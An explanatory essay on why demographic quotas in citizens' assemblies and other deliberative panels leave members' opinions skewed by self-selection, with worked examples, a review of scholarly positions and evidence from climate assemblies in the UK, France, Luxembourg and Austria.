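# Why demographic quotas do not guarantee balanced opinions on deliberative panels

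## How panels are recruited and what a quota can correct

A deliberative panel is a group of ordinary people who learn about a public issue, discuss it and give a considered view. In the best-known kind, the citizens' assembly, roughly 50 to 200 people chosen by lottery meet several times and then make recommendations. In Ireland, two assemblies commissioned by the national legislature led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. By 2021, more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries were running such panels, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Some AI developers have also recruited members of the public to advise on how their systems should behave.

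Nobody elects the members of deliberative panels, so their claim to speak for the public rests on resembling it. Organisers achieve this resemblance mainly through demographic quotas, which require a set number of members with a given census trait, such as an age band or education level. A panel can meet every quota and still differ from the public in its opinions on the topic, depending on who accepts the invitation.

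### From invitation to panel

In a 2020 review for the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė looked at how 282 deliberative processes recruited their members. Of these, 59% used two random stages. Organisers first send invitations to a large random sample of people or households, usually at least 2,000 and up to about 30,000 for a national panel. The people who accept form the volunteer pool. The organisers then fill the seats by holding a second lottery within the pool, using quotas.

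Climate Assembly UK is a well-documented example. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it to consider how the country should reach net zero emissions. Parliament wrote to 30,000 addresses, taking four-fifths from the whole national address file and one-fifth from its most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. The organisers' report, *The path to net zero*, gives 1,748 positive replies, or 5.8% of letters sent, and puts the usual British range at 3–7%. Because the average household holds about two eligible people, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that about 2.9% of the people invited had volunteered. A computer then picked 110 of the volunteers, and 108 turned up for the first weekend. The other 97% of invited people never entered this second lottery, and organisers hold no information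 about them.

In a deliberative poll, a polling company surveys a random sample, usually recruited in a single stage, and some of the respondents then meet, deliberate and answer the same questions again. Members of survey panels do not meet. Jerit and Barabas (2023) describe these panels as lists of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly, from which firms try to fill quotas for each study.

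The same few traits recur in nearly every set of quotas. According to Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, the standard four are age, gender, locality and some indicator of income or education. Climate Assembly UK used seven: age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural residence, and level of concern about climate change. The organisers took their targets for the first six from official statistics, and the members matched them closely. For example, 29.6% of members had a higher-education qualification, against a target of 27.2%.

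Official figures are convenient for reasons that have little to do with opinion. A census covers almost everyone and breaks the results down by place, so organisers can use the same tables for a town or a country. Most of the traits are facts that a volunteer can enter on a registration form in a minute. Organisers are also hard to accuse of rigging the targets, since they did not choose the numbers. The figures do go out of date, but slowly (the education target for England and Wales in 2020 came from the 2011 census). There is no comparable source for opinion, so for the seventh trait, climate concern, the organisers had to rely on one Ipsos MORI poll from July 2019.

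### Filling the seats from a skewed pool

Volunteer pools are quite unlike the population. In *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality*, Gill and Lord examined two pools assembled by the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that recruits panels. For an assembly on the future of UK democracy, 20,000 letters brought in 344 volunteers. Compared with the census for England and Wales, the share of volunteers with a higher-education qualification was about 2.2 times as large, and the share with the lowest qualifications or none was about a third as large. In the other pool, for an assembly on arts and culture in Coventry, the share of highly educated people was about twice that in the census.

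Quotas are meant to correct demographic imbalances among volunteers. An organiser sets a lower and an upper limit for each category, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and any group of volunteers that meets every limit is a valid panel. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, call this the predominant approach in practice. There are usually a very large number of valid panels, so a program called a selection algorithm sets the probability of each and picks one at random.

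Older algorithms filled the seats one person at a time, choosing at each step among people who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. They found valid panels but gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat, typically those with several over-represented traits. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues studied one pool in which 1,727 people competed for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. They found that LEGACY, the program then in common use, gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. Their replacement, LEXIMIN, creates a lottery over a small set of valid panels that makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the same pool, it gave everyone a chance of at least 2.6%.

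Under LEXIMIN, a volunteer who guesses which traits are scarce can sometimes guarantee their own selection by misreporting their traits. To address this, Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed an objective called Goldilocks that discourages both very high and very low chances of selection. The newest approach, from de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) in *Maximally Random Sortition*, makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. The result is the same as drawing random panels from the pool until one meets all the quotas, but the method is much faster.

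All of this improves fairness among volunteers, but it has little effect on opinion, because every one of these algorithms takes the pool and the list of quota traits as given. De Azevedo and Gölz tested what happens to a trait without a quota. Using data from 86 real panel lotteries, they deleted the quotas for one trait at a time, reran the selection and checked how often the panel met the deleted quotas anyway. The standard forms of LEXIMIN and Goldilocks, which spread their lottery over few panels, often had no chance of meeting them; the new method did better. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter somewhat for traits without quotas. But a random draw that uses no information about opinions cannot undo a skew in them, and the skew within each demographic group carries over, on average, from the pool to the panel.

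### The condition on which a quota works

An education quota corrects the number of graduates on a panel. It also corrects the panel's mix of opinions if volunteers think like other people with their level of education. More precisely, willingness to take part must be unrelated to opinion within each demographic group. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that survey statisticians rely on the same condition when they weight a poll to the census.

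Self-selection is the process that breaks the condition. Suppose a share $p$ of some group holds an opinion, and that holders volunteer at rate $a$ and non-holders at rate $b$. Among the group's volunteers the opinion's share is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If $a$ equals $b$, this expression reduces to $p$ and the volunteers are a fair sample of their group. It also equals $p$ when everyone in the group agrees ($p$ is 0 or 1), because self-selection then cannot change the mix of opinions. In every other case, the mix of opinions among volunteers differs from that of the group, and giving the group its correct number of seats does not fix this.

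In a hypothetical population, 40% of people are graduates, and 70% of graduates are worried about the topic, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall, 52% of the population is worried. Graduates make up 70% of the volunteer pool, and within both groups, worried people volunteer at twice the rate of the rest.

| | Share of population | Share of pool | Worried, in population | Worried, among volunteers |
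|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 70% | 70% | 82% |
| Others | 60% | 30% | 40% | 57% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 52% | 75% |

A panel drawn from this pool without quotas is about 75% worried, 23 points above the public. An education quota reduces graduates from 70% of the seats to 40%, which lowers the worried share to 0.4 × 82% + 0.6 × 57%, or about 67%. This removes 8 of the 23 points, so the panel is still 15 points above the public even though its education profile matches the public's.

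The example needs only plausible volunteering rates: 1% for unworried non-graduates, 2% for worried non-graduates, 2.9% for unworried graduates and 5.8% for worried graduates. Together these give an overall response rate of 2.8%, almost exactly the Climate Assembly UK figure. Graduates are less over-represented than in either of Gill and Lord's pools. The result depends on the assumption that worried people volunteer at twice the rate of unworried people with the same education, and the real difference will vary by topic. If worry had made no difference to volunteering, the pool would have been 61% worried only because it held too many graduates, and the quota would have brought the panel to exactly 52%.

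Gill and Lord explain that a skew on a trait without a quota passes to the panel unless that trait correlates strongly with one that has a quota. People often hope that a demographic trait will serve as a proxy in this way, standing in for an unmeasured trait with which it is correlated. In the example, education and worry are clearly correlated, with a 30-point gap between graduates and others, but the quota removes only about a third of the skew. Adding quotas for age or region would help only to the extent that those traits account for both who is worried and who volunteers.

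A quota can even increase opinion skew, a systematic difference between a panel's opinions and the public's. Suppose two groups are the same size and each is evenly split on a question. In the group that volunteers readily, people on both sides are equally likely to volunteer. In the reluctant group, which supplies only 30% of the pool, people on one side are three times as likely to volunteer as people on the other, so its volunteers split 75 to 25. Without a quota, 57.5% of the panel is on that side. A quota that gives each group half the seats raises the figure to 62.5%. It is unclear how often this happens on real panels, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that more demographic balance always means less opinion skew.

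### How likely the condition is to hold

One such failure is visible in Gill and Lord's data because volunteers reported their education. The Sortition Foundation sent extra letters to deprived areas for the democracy assembly, and about a third of the volunteers came from the most deprived three-tenths of areas, slightly more than a proportional share. But over half of the volunteers from these areas had a higher-education qualification, about double the 27% among all adults in England and Wales, and the figure for residents of deprived areas must be lower still. Organisers would have met a quota for deprived areas while giving the seats to an unusual minority of the people who live there. They can correct this by adding an education quota, but they cannot set a quota for an opinion they don't ask about on the registration form.

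There are good reasons to think that opinions follow a similar pattern. The invitation letter normally tells people what the panel is about, and accepting can mean giving up several weekends, so people who care about the subject should be more likely to accept. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), a study of selection algorithms, describes volunteer pools as usually highly self-selected by ideology as well as demographics. Ordinary polls require far less of people, yet the political scientist Michael Bailey doubts that even their respondents are representative once demographics are accounted for. In *Polling at a Crossroads*, he writes that this assumption, which most pollsters make, "was likely never true".

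Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that goes beyond quotas but depends on the same condition. It estimates how likely each volunteer was to accept the invitation, then gives those who were less likely a higher chance of selection. If one person had a 1% probability of joining the pool and another had 4%, the first gets four times the second's chance of being selected from it, so their overall chances of getting a seat are equal. In principle, this gives every group in the population its fair share of seats on average, whether or not a quota covers it. However, the estimates assume that willingness to join depends only on the recorded traits. A worried and an unworried graduate of the same age, sex and region receive the same estimated probability even if one was twice as likely to reply. Applied to the invented pool with education as the only recorded trait, the method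 would give the same 67% as the quota.

Mercer (2017) describes three requirements using terms from causal inference. *Exchangeability* means that researchers have measured everything that correlates with both taking part and the opinion of interest. *Positivity* means that no kind of person with distinctive opinions is systematically missing. *Composition* means that the measured traits appear in the right proportions. Demographic quotas achieve composition for the traits they cover. They do not improve exchangeability, and they depend on positivity because an organiser can only seat people who have volunteered.

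Climate Assembly UK came close to failing on positivity. In the pool data that Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues analysed, only 4 of 1,715 volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change, too few to fill the 6.5 of the 110 seats that would have been their proportional share. A pool that mirrored the population would have held about 100 such people. By the formula above, the unconcerned volunteered at about one twenty-fifth of the rate of everyone else. That ratio is rough because the comparison survey dated from 2016, but no plausible correction would make the two rates similar. The gap between mildly and strongly concerned people is likely to be much smaller, since "not at all concerned" is an extreme category. Sending more letters would have produced enough unconcerned volunteers to fill their seats without changing their share of the pool.

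### Bias and chance

Even a fair lottery produces panels whose opinions differ from the public's by a few percentage points. For a random draw of $n$ people from a population in which a share $p$ holds some view, the standard error (the typical size of the difference) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 100 people and an evenly split public, that is 5 percentage points. If 52% of the public is worried, about 19 in 20 fair draws will contain between 42 and 62 worried people. Roughly one in 500 would contain at least 67, the number in the worked example.

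Chance error shrinks as the panel grows, to about 1.6 points with 1,000 seats, but bias from self-selection does not. A thousand people drawn from the invented pool under an education quota would still be about 67% worried, though the result would look more precise. Quotas do reduce chance error, but only slightly when the trait is weakly related to opinion. In the example, a fair draw of 100 with the right number of graduates has a standard error of 4.8 points instead of 5.0.

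If the 100 members of a single assembly differ from the public by five or six points on one question, chance could easily explain the gap, and the survey used for comparison has errors of its own. Volunteer pools are more informative because they are larger (the standard error for a pool of 1,715 is about 1.2 points), which is one reason Gill and Lord studied pools instead of the panels drawn from them. A lean in the same direction across many separate panels is also hard to attribute to chance.

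## Four views on whether a panel's opinions must match the public's

Among researchers and practitioners who accept that a panel can meet its demographic quotas and still lean one way, there are four views on whether this matters. Some find the remaining difference from public opinion tolerable. Others want organisers to correct it directly. A third group thinks it rules out any claim to represent the public, and a fourth denies that panels were ever meant to match public opinion. Several of the people below hold parts of two views.

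### Demographic quotas are good enough

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together about 150 people in 2019 and 2020 to propose ways to cut emissions. Its organisers set quotas for gender, age, occupation, education, region and type of settlement, but decided against one for climate attitudes. In *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?*, Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021) accept that an attitude quota (a rule that the panel contain a set number of people holding a given prior opinion) could in principle bring a panel closer to the public. They object that, in practice, it is hard to find a source for opinions that is nearly as reliable as the census. For example, the share of people who count as "worried" depends on how the pollster words the question.

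Fabre and colleagues also argue that a panel should be compared with the existing Parliament as well as with a perfect assembly. They consider the French Parliament demographically and politically unrepresentative because of its two-round, single-member voting system, and note that it often passes laws most people oppose. If a panel represents the public better than the legislature it advises, a moderate skew in its opinions is a weak reason to reject it.

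Fournier and colleagues made a similar case in 2011 for three citizens' assemblies on electoral reform, in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. Boulianne, in *Beyond the Usual Suspects*, reports that Fournier's team expected members' preferences to be closer to the public's than those of elected politicians. They also responded to the complaint that the assemblies contained too many graduates. In an opinion poll, people with different levels of education held much the same views on the policies under discussion, so correcting the imbalance would have changed little. That is a sound response to the complaint about graduates, but it doesn't address the possibility that volunteers differ from other people with the same education.

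The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people met to discuss crime. Its organisers recruited a random sample instead of filling quotas, and Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell defend that sample in *Considered Opinions*. According to Boulianne, they called the differences between participants and the public "fairly modest" and said ordinary polls generally have the same sort of bias. This implies that anyone who relies on opinion polls has little reason to hold a panel to a stricter standard.

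Some practitioners make a weaker claim. Kyle Redman, who designs and runs panels, calls them "broadly representative – just not statistically representative" in *How representative is it really?*, an exchange with the researchers Paolo Spada and Tiago Peixoto. Redman thinks panels are more representative than traditional consultations, and would improve them by getting more people to accept invitations. For a proposed Australian assembly on housing affordability, Redman's team suggested paying members A$3,000 for eight weekend meetings.

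Redman also relies on a voting rule. The panels Redman works on adopt a proposal only if at least 80% of members support it, which leaves a wide margin for error. In the previous section's example, the panel was 15 points more worried than the public. If the final vote were skewed by the same amount, a proposal with 80% support on the panel would still have 65% support among the public.

### Organisers should measure and balance opinions

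Boulianne, who helped design the participant surveys for four deliberations on climate-related topics, thinks the usual reliance on demographics is often "clearly flawed". The standard traits may not predict what people think about the topic, though some sometimes do. In the British Columbia assembly, for example, members of visible minorities differed from other members in their preferences about electoral reform, so having too few of them could have mattered. But organisers have to find out whether a trait predicts opinions on each topic, and once they are collecting data on opinions, they may as well use it directly.

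Proponents of this view also care about the quality of the discussion. A panel is supposed to test arguments against each other, which is difficult if almost no member holds one of the main positions. A mix of ages and regions does not ensure, for example, that someone will argue against a carbon tax.

Proposals differ on when organisers should collect data on panellists' attitudes. Gastil, Knobloch and Kelly recommended in 2012 that organisers survey attendees on ideology as well as demographics and compare the answers with census and survey figures. Readers of the final report could then see how far the panel differed from the public, but it would be too late to change the membership. Boulianne would assess attitudes during recruitment, so that organisers could adjust it before the panel meets. An attitude quota is the strictest way to do this.

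The French researchers hold an intermediate position. In a volume of data on the climate convention, Apouey and colleagues say it is essential to measure the selection biases that recruitment introduces, since a panel with the right demographic structure may still have quite different preferences from the population. Some of the same researchers doubt that a reliable target for an attitude quota exists. These positions are compatible because a survey can reveal a large skew even if it is not reliable enough to determine how many seats each opinion should get.

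Boulianne thinks the comparison with ordinary polls weakens the defence of panels. Organisers present panels as more inclusive than other ways of consulting the public, so a panel that reproduces the bias of polls fails by their own standard. That bias also makes the evidence that panels differ only modestly from the public less convincing. If the people who avoid panels also avoid polls, a panel's opinions can closely match a poll's and still be some way from the public's.

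The reliability objection is weaker when the skew is extreme. People "not at all concerned" about climate change were almost absent from the Climate Assembly UK pool. Even if the comparison survey had been wrong by half, it would have been a much better guide to the public than the pool. But when the pool is only a few points off on a question, a quota based on a mediocre survey could easily do more harm than good.

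An opinion quota is also harder to defend for an unfamiliar technical question than for abortion or immigration. Boulianne cites a warning from Bächtiger, Setälä and Grönlund that people may have no clear opinions on scientifically complex issues before they deliberate. The quota would then sort volunteers by answers they made up on the spot.

### No small voluntary panel can speak for the public

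In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) describe themselves as advocates of panels, but want organisers to stop justifying panels as representative. They identify four obstacles to representativeness: panels are small, members influence each other, invitation lists are incomplete and most people invited refuse.

Robert Dahl, the political scientist who first proposed such panels, envisioned about 1,000 members, but the median panel in the OECD's database has 40. If 60% of the public supports a policy, most random samples of 40 people would show between 45% and 75% support, so some panels would begin deliberating with a majority opposed to it.

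The obstacle of mutual influence requires a distinction. *Input representativeness* is how well members' initial views reflect the public's. *Output representativeness* is how closely the panel's decision matches what the whole public would decide after a similar process. Spada and Peixoto compare a panel to one group in a medical trial that treats whole groups together, so that everyone in it shares whatever was peculiar to that group. Suppose that separate panels drawn from the same public would vary in their final results, purely because of how the discussion went, with a standard deviation of $\tau$. With $k$ panels of $m$ members each, the standard error of their average result is roughly

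$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{km}}$$

Adding members to a single panel shrinks only the second term. With an invented $\tau$ of 8 percentage points and evenly split opinion, one panel of 100 would have a standard error of about 9.4 points, one panel of 1,000 about 8.2, and the average of ten separate panels of 100 about 3. The formula shows why Spada and Peixoto think a strong claim to represent the public would require several parallel panels drawn from one large representative sample. They know of no case where anyone has done this. Averaging is also straightforward only when every panel ranks the same options, as in a deliberative poll. If each panel writes its own proposals, there is no obvious way to combine them.

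Refusals would be a problem even across a large set of panels. Among 343 cases with usable figures in the OECD's database, the median acceptance rate was 4%, and nine-tenths had rates below 11%. Spada and Peixoto cite research by Vincent Jacquet on why people decline. Some have scheduling conflicts or prefer to concentrate on their private lives, while others dislike public meetings, doubt their own ability to contribute, feel alienated from politics or expect the panel to have no effect. Several of these reasons could plausibly be correlated with distinctive political opinions. Pollsters can give extra weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, but panel members expect their votes to count equally.

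Spada and Peixoto then consider the usual defences. Quotas ensure some variety, but small panels cannot include every combination of traits. With five age groups, five income groups, five education levels, five regions and two genders, a panel would need $5^4 \times 2 = 1{,}250$ members to include one person of each combination. Organisers therefore tend to balance some traits separately, so a panel can have the right number of young people and of non-graduates without having any young non-graduates. Redman replies that nobody needs that degree of detail, and that some reasonable level of representation must be compatible with good discussion.

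Spada and Peixoto are also sceptical of the 80% rule because it makes change harder, including radical change that most of the public might want. The rule protects against a skewed panel recommending something unpopular, but such a panel could still block something popular. They also point out that absent people cannot persuade anyone. If the missing members would have brought arguments that changed everyone's mind, the panel may vote almost unanimously for an option that a more representative panel would have rejected. Subtracting 15 points from the final vote does not account for this.

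Finally, Spada and Peixoto dispute the argument that panels are at least more inclusive than open meetings. Panels usually spend far more on outreach, so the comparison is unfair, and the only study they know of that compared similar processes found little difference. They worry that a lottery among the few who accept just replaces the usual attendees with another atypical group. None of this rebuts the comparison Fabre and colleagues draw with Parliament.

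Spada and Peixoto would keep panels but have organisers claim less for them. An organiser could aim to fix a known failure of inclusion, as a 2014 citizens' assembly in Vancouver did when it set out to include renters, whom a planning process had failed to recruit. Random invitations also make it harder for an organised minority to take over a consultation. When the Obama White House let people vote on questions for the president, seven of the ten most popular budget questions were about legalising marijuana, after a pressure group's campaign. Campaigners cannot arrange to receive a random invitation, so this benefit does not depend on the panel's opinions matching the public's.

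Stephen Webb, of the British think tank Policy Exchange, takes a more restrictive view and would leave contentious conflicts of rights to Parliament, as the only forum with the legitimacy to settle them. Webb (2025) argues in *Citizens' Assemblies* that panels have defects in both their membership and their group dynamics, even when organisers act with integrity. Webb supports this by comparing panels' recommendations with later popular votes, and expects panels to do worst on emotive subjects such as abortion and assisted suicide.

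Webb and Fabre's team both compare panels with parliaments. Fabre's team asks which body resembles the public more, while Webb holds that legitimacy belongs to Parliament and that a closer resemblance would not transfer it to a panel. The political theorist Cristina Lafont gives a fuller version of Webb's argument, which Elstub and Khoban summarise in *Citizens' assemblies*. She argues that the public neither authorises a panel's members nor holds them to account, and that members may change their minds in ways the public has not. Letting them decide would mean asking everyone else to defer blindly to a few people. This objection applies even if the panel's initial opinions match the public's perfectly. Lafont still sees a use for panels that challenge majority opinion or raise issues early, provided they do not make the decisions.

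### Panels should bring in social perspectives

Other theorists would keep demographic quotas for the social perspectives they bring to a panel. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young distinguished people's opinions, which are conclusions, from their social perspective, which is the set of experiences, questions and assumptions they start from because of their position in society. Two renters may disagree about rent control, yet both may raise problems that would not occur to a homeowner. On this account, a quota for renters succeeds if it brings in that experience, because it was not meant to predict how renters would vote.

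Anne Phillips, a British political theorist, made a related argument for quotas for women in parliaments. Parties can offer voters competing ideas, but some concerns have not yet become anyone's policy. If members of an excluded group are absent while others work out the options, those concerns may never come up. Young and Phillips wrote mainly about elected bodies and public debate, but their reasoning also applies to panels. Elstub and Khoban describe diversity of social perspectives as one purpose of demographic quotas.

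How closely a panel should mirror the public depends on its purpose. A deliberative poll is meant to estimate what the public would think if it were better informed, so the proportion of panelists holding each view matters a great deal. A health agency that wants to discover what worries people about a new technology needs to hear every important concern, and how many people share each one matters less. Most citizens' assemblies fall in between because they both develop proposals and vote on them.

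For some purposes, exact proportions can be a disadvantage. A group that makes up 3% of the population would get three seats on a panel of 100. If members talk at tables of eight, at least nine tables will have nobody from that group. Six seats would roughly double the group's presence while shifting the panel's overall composition by only three percentage points. Boulianne gives real examples of such oversampling. One Irish panel included extra residents of the district due to host a waste treatment plant, and the Canadian part of a global climate consultation included extra Indigenous and northern people. Boulianne therefore supports paying more attention to opinions and, in some cases, deliberately departing from the population's proportions.

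Holders of this view also expect members to change their minds, so a match at the start seems less important to them. Someone who arrives opposed to a policy and leaves in favour of it has done what the organisers hoped. But Spada and Peixoto can reply that who is in the room affects which way people move, so starting opinions could matter because members are open to persuasion.

Self-selection is a problem for perspectives too. The highly educated volunteers from deprived areas in Gill and Lord's data may have known what it is like to live in a poor neighbourhood, but probably not what it is like to live in one without qualifications. People who get a seat on the panel are also not guaranteed to be heard. Elstub and Khoban count Young among the "difference democrats", who warn that other participants may treat marginalised people's arguments and ways of speaking as unreasonable.

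### What the disagreement turns on

The dispute is partly about whether panels that meet demographic quotas still have skewed opinions in practice. If they rarely do, an attitude quota has little to correct, but Spada and Peixoto's concerns about size and group effects would remain, as would Lafont's about authority.

If skew remains, its size matters. Researchers measure it by comparing the panel's opinions with those in a population survey, called the benchmark. A difference of three points would support those who call the problem modest, but a difference of 25 points would be hard to describe that way. The benchmark may miss some of the same people as the panel, so a small measured difference is weaker evidence of a modest problem than it seems. A large difference is harder to dismiss, provided that both groups answered the same question at about the same time, before the panel heard any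 evidence.

It is also unclear how often a skewed membership changes a panel's recommendations. If deliberation leaves the skew unchanged, a 15-point skew could reverse a vote on which the public is split 45 to 55, but not one on which it is split 20 to 80. Discussion might instead shrink or enlarge the skew. The hardest effect to detect would be a proposal missing from the agenda because nobody present thought of it. Phillips's argument and Spada and Peixoto's example of the missing persuaders both depend on effects of this kind, which a count of final votes would not reveal.

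Finally, organisers need to know whether they can correct a skew without too much expense or controversy. An attitude quota requires a credible survey, an extra question on the registration form and enough volunteers with the scarce opinion. Someone must also choose the opinions to set quotas for, and this invites accusations of rigging that quotas based on census traits mostly avoid. Higher pay and more persistent recruitment might reduce the skew without that choice, but they cost more, and Spada and Peixoto caution that larger incentives could introduce new biases.

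## Opinions on the topic in climate assemblies

Climate assemblies offer some of the most direct evidence on opinion skew, because governments have commissioned many of them and pollsters regularly ask the public about climate change. Good comparisons between members' opinions and the public's are still scarce. *Citizen participation in climate politics* (Griessler, Alonso Raposo and colleagues, 2026) identified 74 climate assemblies held in Europe between 2010 and 2024, but found independent expert evaluations for only a few.

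The organisers of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate (2019–20), Luxembourg's Klima-Biergerrot (2022) and Austria's Klimarat (2022) balanced the members' demographics but not their attitudes. Researchers put the same questions to members and to the public, and in all three cases members were more favourable to climate action. The gap was large in Austria and Luxembourg. It looks smaller in France, where the researchers still concluded that the convention was "broadly representative".

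### How closely members matched the census

President Macron's government set up the French convention after the Yellow Vest protests and asked it how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels "in a spirit of social justice". The polling company Harris Interactive called randomly generated phone numbers, 85% of them mobile, to fill six demographic quotas, including education and region. Fabre and colleagues report how many people remained at each stage of recruitment.

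| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Telephone numbers generated | 300,000 |
| Existing numbers contacted | 96,500 |
| People who picked up or answered a text message | 11,400 |
| People willing to take part | 4,100 |
| Members and substitutes selected | 191 |
| Present on the first day | 159 |

Of the 11,400 people who responded, 700 were ineligible and 6,600 declined. Most of the 4,100 who were willing either dropped out later or had a profile that the panel already included. The number of willing people was 4.2% of the numbers contacted, about the median rate for deliberative panels. The CESE, the state advisory council that hosted the convention, says recruiters contacted more than 255,000 people, which would make the rate 1.6%, but it may have counted every number they tried.

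People with few qualifications were especially likely to refuse, even though the organisers paid a daily allowance and compensated members for lost income, travel and childcare. Members matched the population only approximately, even on traits with a quota. On the first day, 41% of members had not passed the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school, compared with 50% of the population. A quarter lived in the Paris region, compared with 18% nationally.

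Luxembourg's government relied much less on chance. The polling institute Ilres chose the assembly's 100 members (60 full members and 40 substitutes) from a pool of 1,100 volunteers. According to *Evaluation report of the 2022 Luxembourg Climate Citizens' Assembly* (Paulis, Kies and Verhasselt, 2024), Ilres built this pool by calling 1,500 random telephone numbers, inviting the roughly 11,000 people on its own survey panel, and running an open call for volunteers, which the government promoted. The evaluators estimate that only about 20% of members came from the random calls. Luxembourg is therefore a poor test of the usual two-stage lottery, since an open call lets enthusiasts put themselves forward.

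Ilres selected members by age, gender, nationality, education, and place of work and residence. Nationality is especially important in Luxembourg, where almost half the population holds a foreign or second citizenship and foreign residents cannot vote in national elections. In the assembly, 52% of members held only Luxembourg citizenship, nearly the same as the 53% in the population.

How closely the assembly matched the population on education depends on which population figures are used. In the figures Ilres used, 39% of the population had at least four years of higher education, compared with 41% of members. In OECD figures, only 30% of the population had a master's degree, so highly educated people were overrepresented by about 10 percentage points. People with no more than upper secondary education were underrepresented by about 10 points (36% of members against 46% of the population).

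In Austria, the Ministry of Climate Action planned for 100 members, and about 82 took part. Both the Austrian organisers and Ilres asked volunteers about their climate attitudes during recruitment, but neither made real use of the answers when choosing members.

### What members thought before they deliberated

The Austrian comparison is the cleanest. Praprotnik, Ingruber and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Report of the Austrian 'Klimarat'*, handed out questionnaires at registration on the first morning, and 76 of the 82 people present returned them. Between nine days and just over three weeks later, the polling company Gallup asked 2,000 residents the same questions.

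| | Members | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried about climate change | 59% | about 25% |
| Very or rather worried | 96% | about 75% |
| Fully agree that humans cause climate change | 67% | 37% |
| Fully or rather agree | 96% | 81% |
| Disagree that the climate can be protected without restrictions on individuals | 75% | 62% |
| Disagree that Austria is too small to contribute much | 79% | 63% |

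A random sample of 76 people from a public that is 25% very worried has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 34 points in the share who are very worried. Counting the mildly worried too reduces the gap to 21 points, but it runs in the same direction. Organisers who wanted to set an attitude quota would have to choose one of these cut-offs.

People who were not very worried about climate change were the most underrepresented group in the Klimarat. About 23% of the public were "rather not" or "not at all" worried, which would correspond to 17 of the 76 members who answered. At most three members gave either answer, and none chose "not at all".

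Praprotnik and colleagues cannot rule out that members became more worried after learning the topic from their invitations. They point to the British climate assembly, where worry rose between the invitation and the start, though the increase was not statistically significant. They also found that members and the public did not differ on one subject, their knowledge and assessment of the Austrian government's climate policy. Self-selection had evidently not made members unusual in every opinion about the climate.

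In Luxembourg, the researchers surveyed 81 assembly members in February 2022, after a launch event but before the first working weekend, and 3,025 members of the public in March. The table shows the demographic figures beside the opinions.

| | Members | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg citizenship only | 52% | 53% |
| Women | 49% | 50% |
| Aged 65 or over | 14% | 18% |
| Living comfortably or very comfortably on their income | 67% | 54% |
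| Climate among the two most important issues | 87% | 35% |
| Put the environment before jobs | 77% | at most 51% |
| Very interested in politics | 43% | 24% |
| Satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |
| Average position from 0 (left) to 10 (right) | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The 52-point gap between members and the public in the importance they gave climate change probably overstates how unusual the members were. Members had just attended the launch of a climate assembly when they answered. The public answered between 8 and 21 March, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, when war and energy prices had probably made climate change a lower priority for many people.

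Opinions on whether to put the environment or jobs first should be less sensitive to the news, but the published figures conflict. In a later experiment on how residents react to the assembly's make-up, the researchers told respondents that 77% of members put the environment before jobs and economic opportunities, while 51% of the public put the economy first. Their own tables appear to show instead that 51% of the public put the environment first. The error makes little difference, because the gap between members and the public is at least 28 points on the first reading and 26 on the second.

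The gaps of about 20 points in political interest and satisfaction with the government are also too large to attribute to chance in a group of 81. However, the satisfaction figure depends on the cut-off, and the public's share is nearer 42% if only scores of 6 or more out of 10 count as satisfied. Members and the public had similar levels of trust in parliament, parties and politicians, but members trusted scientists much more than the public did.

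The nationality quota gave seats to people whom national elections exclude, in almost exactly the right proportion, but the assembly still had far too few people who put the economy first. After two weekends, about a third of the members thought the assembly was not representative enough, and by the end about half did. One told interviewers that "everyone who applied obviously had an interest in the topic before".

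In France, members' views were closer to the public's. Fabre's team surveyed members on 4 October 2019, the first day of the convention, and compared their answers with several national polls and two surveys of its own. Both groups had similar views on how serious the consequences of climate change would be, whether the world would manage to limit climate change, and whether people needed to change their way of life. They also ranked climate policies in much the same order.

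However, members rated those policies more favourably. They were somewhat more likely to blame climate change on human activity and to want France to move ahead of other countries, and much more likely to see lobbies as an obstacle. The two groups broadly agreed on the scale of the problem, but members were keener to act.

Some of the differences had little to do with climate. Members gave more weight than the public to community work and protecting the environment. They also valued imagination and independence more, and obedience less, as qualities for children to learn. The widest gap was about the convention itself, with 87% of members confident that randomly selected citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues, compared with about three in ten of the public.

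### Why the French researchers call the convention broadly representative

Fabre and colleagues acknowledge that members were "somewhat more favorable to climate policies" at the start. They still call the convention broadly representative, mainly because the public supported what it proposed. All but one of the convention's proposals they tested in their surveys had majority support. The exception was a cut in the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, which had also divided the convention, passing with 59.7% of the vote, far less than other measures received.

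This is decent evidence that the convention did not take a direction most people opposed. The first of the team's two surveys took place before the convention published its proposals, so publicity for them cannot account for the support.

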